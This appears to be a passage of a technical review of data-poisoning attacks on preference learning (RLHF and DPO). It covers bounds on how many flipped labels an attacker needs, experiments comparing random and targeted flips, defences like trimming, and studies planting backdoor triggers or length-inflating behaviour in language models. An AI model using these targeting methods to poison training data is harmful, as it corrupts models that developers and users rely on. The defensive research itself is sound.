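Nika and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One fits a reward model and then trains a policy on its scores. The other uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

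The attack on a reward model is easy to calculate when there is no honest data. A penalty of strength λ pulls the fitted weights towards zero, and the attacker's comparisons have to hold them at target weights ω. If the target model, the one with weights ω, assigns a quality difference x to the two outputs of a pair, that pair contributes x/(1 + e^x) to holding the weights in place. These contributions must add up to λ times the squared length of ω. A pair contributes most, about 0.28, when x is about 1.28 and the target model gives the answer a probability of 78%. A pair contributes little if the target model predicts its answer with near certainty. With λ = 1 and target weights of length 5, the attacker needs 90 copies of the best pair.

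When there is honest data, the bound for reward models is much less informative. For single-step tasks, the attacker needs at most 2n|ω|/0.28 additional comparisons, where n is the number of honest ones and |ω| is the length of the target weights. With 100,000 honest comparisons and the same target, this is about 3.6 million, 36 times the size of the honest dataset, but the true number may be far smaller. Another upper bound in the same paper rises when the honest data cover some direction poorly, although such data should be easier for an attacker to override.

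For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons an attacker must add. Ignoring the tolerance, it is about λD²/0.28 − n, where D is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference policy from which training starts, and n is the number of honest comparisons. With no honest data, their upper bound has the same form, so the number the attacker needs is known up to the tolerance. But the lower bound falls as honest data is added. With λ = 1 and D = 5, it reaches zero at 90 honest comparisons, so for any realistic dataset it doesn't rule out an attack that adds only a few comparisons.

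The same problem limits their comparison of the two learners. They conclude that the farther the target is from the reference policy, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference, compared with a learner that uses a reward model. That conclusion requires λD²/0.28 to exceed the number of honest comparisons, where D is the distance between the target and the reference. With 100,000 comparisons and λ = 1, D must be more than 167. Nika and colleagues consider the condition mild because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference. But each output's features have length at most 1 in their model, so a distance of 167 could change the log-odds between two replies by more than 300, far more than an attacker needs to make one reply nearly certain.

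## How much damage do flipped comparisons do in experiments on language models?

Flips chosen to mislead do several times as much damage as the same number of random flips, as the proofs suggest. In the most detailed recent experiment, reversing a random 30% of the labels moved the trained policy a little, and reversing 30% chosen to mislead moved it about seven times as far. That experiment trained only a simple policy, on text that a small frozen language model had turned into numbers. Theory can predict the effect of each flip in this setting. Older experiments with whole language models show changes in behaviour, such as longer answers.

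### Thirty per cent of the labels, flipped in three ways

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model without a separate reward model. For each comparison, it raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to the version it started from.

The experiment, from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, applied DPO to 160,000 comparisons between Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). A frozen text encoder turned each prompt and reply into 384 features, and the policy learned one weight per feature, so this is the linear model with d = 384. The researchers then flipped 30% of the labels (48,000), which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

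They flipped comparisons at random, flipped those whose two replies had the most dissimilar features, or flipped a set that together pushed the policy towards a target. The target was as far from the starting weights as clean training moves them, but in the opposite direction.

To measure the damage, the researchers compared each policy with one trained on the unflipped labels. They computed the KL divergence between the two policies' probabilities over 100 candidate replies and averaged it over 5,000 new prompts. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. For scale, it is 0.041 from a fair coin to one that lands heads 64% of the time, and 0.289 from a fair coin to one that lands heads 83% of the time. KL divergence measures how much the policy changed, not whether its replies got worse.

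| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Most dissimilar pairs | Aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a pull towards the start | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The first row agrees with the theory of random mistakes. Random flips at this rate shrink every preference gap to 40% of its true size without reversing any of them, so the policy becomes less decisive but keeps the same preferences. Ten runs with different random flips gave almost the same result.

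Many random flips also had no effect. In 35,256 comparisons, the two replies had identical features, probably because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens (pieces of words) and a long prompt leaves no room for the reply. About 10,600 of the random flips would have fallen on these comparisons. An attacker who can see the features avoids them, just as a strong adversary avoids flipping pairs that the learner never plays.

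Flipping the comparisons with the most dissimilar replies did nearly four times as much damage as flipping random ones, and choosing flips to aim at a target did seven times as much. Only 42% of the targeted flips were among the 48,000 most dissimilar pairs. The flips' shared direction therefore mattered more than how hard each one pushed.

The targeted attack used knowledge of the whole dataset, the features, the training method and even the policy that clean training would have produced. The figure of 0.289 also comes from one attack on one dataset, so the factor of seven is a rough guide at best.

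### Why a cure for random errors makes an attack worse

The last row of the table gives the most direct comparison between random and deliberate flips. The method in that row corrects the training objective for random errors at a known rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate of 30%. It reduced the damage from random flips by three quarters but nearly quadrupled the damage from the aimed attack.

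At a 30% error rate, the correction gives each label a weight of 1.75 and the opposite label a weight of −0.75, so one flip changes the training signal 2.5 times as much as it does in plain DPO. Random flips at this rate shrink every preference to 40% of its size, and multiplying by 2.5 restores it. Targeted flips don't shrink all preferences equally, so the correction amplifies their effect along with the rest of the signal.

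Trimming has a different weakness. It removes the 30% of comparisons with the most dissimilar replies, because a flip there could change the training signal most. This works well when the attacker flips exactly those comparisons. Against the aimed attack, it removes 20,232 flipped labels and 27,768 unflipped ones. The share of flipped labels among the remaining 112,000 comparisons falls from 30% to about 25%, but the policy ends up further from the clean one than without trimming, because the removed comparisons carried a lot of correct information and the remaining flips still pushed in the same direction.

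Trimming depends only on how different the two replies are, while the weights in RCDB also depend on how many other comparisons provide information about the same features.

The pull towards the start is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. It cut the damage from the aimed attack from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it a little further. On clean data, however, the pull alone changed the policy by 0.069, more than the 0.041 that 48,000 random flips cause in plain DPO. The proofs show the same trade-off, in which a learner that can withstand many flips does worse when there are none.

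### How the damage grows

The same paper repeats the aimed attack at four sizes, on samples of 6,000 comparisons from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF contains comparisons of how helpful and harmless an assistant's replies are, and UltraFeedback uses ratings from an AI model. The table shows the damage with plain DPO and then with the pull. These tests used only two candidate replies per prompt, so their results can't be compared with those in the first table.

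| Labels flipped | SHP | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (5%) | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.023 |
| 600 (10%) | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 1,200 (20%) | 0.076 / 0.040 | 0.083 / 0.065 | 0.049 / 0.030 |
| 1,800 (30%) | 0.110 / 0.043 | 0.120 / 0.072 | 0.071 / 0.032 |

With plain DPO, the damage grows roughly in proportion to the share of flipped comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.004 per percentage point on the first two datasets and a little over 0.002 on the third. The pull helps only when the attack is large. At 5% flipped, it makes the damage about twice as large or more. At 10%, the two methods are close on SHP and UltraFeedback, and from 20% the pull is clearly better on all three datasets.

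The figures for small attacks may understate what a few flips can do. The researchers planned one attack with 1,800 flips and used its first part for the smaller sizes, so the 300-flip attack has a target that takes far more flips to reach. An attacker with only 300 flips could choose a more modest target, perhaps the replies on a single subject.

### The number of flips or their share?

Every sample in that table has 6,000 comparisons, so 5% is always 300 flips, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the number or the share of flips determines the damage. For this simple policy, though, we can calculate the answer.

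*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses label flips in DPO with the same kind of linear policy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and offline means that the comparisons come from a fixed dataset.) Each comparison pulls the weights in some direction, and training settles where the pulls cancel. A flip changes one pull by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. To make training settle at the attacker's target, the flips must cancel the combined pull of the honest data there. If β is the strength that DPO gives to each comparison, one flip cancels at most 2β, so the number of flips needed is at least the combined pull divided by 2β. With β = 1 and a combined pull of 1,000, the attacker needs at least 500 flips.

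If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, their combined pull grows about tenfold, and so does the number of flips an attacker needs. The share of comparisons that must be flipped stays the same, which agrees with the guarantees of Nika and colleagues and others for fixed datasets. But if the extra comparisons are about other subjects, they add nothing to the pull on this one, so the attacker needs the same number of flips as before, which is a smaller share of the larger dataset.

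The bound gives the fewest flips that could work, and an attack may need more. Yang, Xu and Lai also prove that some attacks can't succeed. If no two comparisons pull in similar directions, 100 flips that each change a pull by 2 can shift the total by at most 20, compared with 200 if they all pull the same way. But this guarantee depends on the most similar pair in the whole dataset, so two near-identical comparisons, which large datasets usually contain, are enough to make it as weak as the simpler bound.

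The researchers' main test on real data flips 7 of 50 comparisons from SHP (14%). The resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. The test was easier for the attacker than it sounds, because the researchers first drew a set of flips and defined the target by its effect, so they knew that seven flips could reach it. The result shows that an attacker can find the right flips, but not that seven flips are enough to produce a policy the attacker would want.

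Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but that may not protect developers. In this test, a quick approximate method found the same seven flips as a slower, more thorough one, and the aimed attack on 160,000 comparisons used the quick method.

### Attacks while the learner is still asking

The learner can choose its own comparisons if people answer during training. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that compares each new run with one fixed reference run. If earlier answers don't already determine the run's quality score, the learner asks for the same comparison m times and converts the average answer into a score.

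Their attacker flips answers so that every run that departs from a target policy looks worthless. They prove that the learner then ends up with a policy very close to the target, provided that the reference run either follows the target policy or is truly worthless. The attack needs few flips because the learner soon stops trying the runs that look bad. The number of questions put to people also doesn't grow with the length of training, so neither does the total number of flips. That number is therefore what matters for a learner that chooses its own comparisons, as in the two-option example, where 2,000 flips misled a learner for a million rounds. Measured as a share of all training runs, the same attack would look smaller as training went on.

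The defence by Yang, Lyu and colleagues raises each quality score by an allowance for possible flips, which depends on how many answers the attacker can change. If that number is fixed, repeating the question makes the allowance smaller. If the attacker can flip 5 of 100 answers about a run, the average is off by at most 0.05. If the link function has a slope of at least 0.105, the quality score is then off by at most about 0.48. With 1,000 answers and the same 5 flips, the score is off by at most about 0.05. If the attacker can instead flip 5% of the answers however many there are, repeating the question doesn't make the allowance smaller.

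Repetition also takes many judgements. The number of repeats in their theorem is of order 1/(ε₀κ)², where ε₀ is the accuracy required, multiplied by a measure of how complicated the possible reward functions are. With ε₀ = 0.1 and κ = 0.105, the first factor alone is about 9,000. No one would collect that many judgements of one pair of replies, so the theorem gives little guidance on what a few repeats would achieve.

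RCDB instead weights the answers, which needs no repeats, though it too requires an upper limit on the number of flips. When Ni and Lai simulated four kinds of attack, their weighted algorithm consistently had lower regret than the same algorithm without weights.

### What happened to whole language models

Experiments on complete language models measured behaviour more directly, although they tested older models. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a secret trigger that would make a model produce harmful answers to any request. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations corrupted the reward model, but the attack carried over to the trained policy only at higher shares, which they call likely impractical. A corrupted reward model therefore doesn't always produce a corrupted policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so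 it may not offer this partial protection.

*RLHFPoison* (2024) describes an attack that flips selected preference labels to make a language model write longer answers, which take more computation. The model's safety performance didn't suffer, so safety tests alone would not have revealed the attack. The attack could also make a model give longer answers only when a question contained a trigger word. In another early experiment, *Best-of-Venom* by Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), the attacker added poisoned comparisons to the data.

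These results suggest that a few well-chosen false labels can change one behaviour without affecting the rest. The simple DPO experiments don't test this, because their aimed attack is meant to reverse everything training teaches.

The simple experiments also can't test whether linear quality scores describe a whole model well, because they assume linear scores. With the features they use, the policy can't tell the two replies apart in 22% of the SHP comparisons. In a whole model, training changes the features, so the effect of a flip depends on when the model encounters it during training. The October 2026 paper derives a formula for this changing effect, but its guarantees don't cover the effect. Its tests beyond the linear case use a network with eight hidden units on frozen text features, and the researchers call them preliminary.

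### Disagreement is not corruption

People who compare replies often disagree, and it is tempting to treat the disagreement rate as an estimate of how many labels are false. The two are different. Suppose two people independently judge pairs of replies on some subject and disagree 42% of the time. At least three situations would produce this rate:

- Seven people in ten prefer the cautious reply, three in ten prefer the confident one, and nobody makes a mistake.
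- Everyone prefers the cautious reply but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time.
- An attacker has turned a 70/30 preference into 30/70 by flipping 40% of the answers.

An attacker can reverse a preference without changing the disagreement rate. Asking the same people again separates differences in taste from random mistakes, because stable tastes produce the same answers and random mistakes don't. It doesn't reveal the attacker, who can flip the second answers too.

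In the first case, people also don't share a single true preference. The proofs assume one true probability for each pair of options, and a 70/30 split satisfies that assumption if the probability is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the cautious reply. But a policy that always gives the cautious reply then has zero regret, even though three in ten people like the other reply better. Counting their answers as flips would treat 30% of the data as corrupted when none of it is.

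*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) attributes annotators' wrong or inconsistent labels to personal bias, unclear context and lack of training. Its method treats such labels as rare outliers and estimates them together with the reward model, using a penalty that keeps their number small. This suits scattered mistakes but, like trimming, doesn't suit a successful attack on one subject or a shared bias, because the honest answers then look like the outliers.

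### What to do when collecting comparisons

Repeating judgements helps most for cases that appear rarely in the data. If a dataset has 20 comparisons on some subject and people choose one kind of reply 70% of the time, four flips produce a tie. With 200 comparisons, it takes 40 flips. The extra 180 comparisons would be less than 0.2% of a dataset of 100,000. They can be about different pairs if they test the same preference, but they need to come from different people, because a shared bias or an attacker who answers a fixed share of the questions will affect the repeats as well.

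Yang, Lyu and colleagues build repeated judgements into their learner and analyse them mathematically. The DPO experiments used one label per comparison, so they don't show how well a few repeats work.

If each annotator can label only a limited number of comparisons, corrupting a large share of the data takes several people. The limit should apply to each subject as well as to the whole dataset. Suppose 500 of 100,000 comparisons are about one subject, and 70% of people prefer the same kind of reply. An annotator who may label 1% of the whole dataset could label all 500 and decide the outcome alone. With a limit of 25 per subject, an annotator who always gives the unpopular answer changes only about 17 or 18 results, and it would take six such annotators to produce a tie. One person with six accounts could still do this, so the limit works only if the developer can tell annotators apart.

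None of the DPO experiments tests a limit on how many comparisons each annotator labels, since their attackers may flip any label in the dataset. The arithmetic for such a limit is simple, but an experiment could show its drawbacks in practice. A strict limit requires more annotators, who may be less experienced and could make more random mistakes.

The third precaution, setting a tolerance for flips before training, is the only one of the three that the DPO experiments tested. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* flipped 20% of 6,000 labels and varied the share that the defender assumed was flipped from 0% to 32%. Trimming without the pull generally got worse as the assumed share rose. On SHP, the damage went from 0.074 with no trimming to 0.089 at an assumed 32%. With the pull, the damage was 0.039 without trimming and 0.036 at an assumed 32%. Nearly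 all the benefit came from the pull, and when it was used, a wrong guess about the number of flips made little difference.

This result is better than the theory gives reason to expect, since the guarantee applies only if the assumed number of flips is at least the true number. But it comes from one kind of attack at one size. The pull also worsens results when there are few flips or none, and on these three datasets it helped only when the attacker flipped more than about 10% of the labels.

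The researchers also tried choosing the assumed share by checking which setting came closest to the clean policy on held-out comparisons. For trimming without the pull, no trimming came closest in eight of nine runs, although 20% of the labels were false. A share chosen this way is therefore not an estimate of how many labels an attacker has flipped. Developers with real data also have no clean policy to compare with, so they would have to choose the share from what they know about how they collected the labels, or keep a small set of comparisons from trusted judges for the check.
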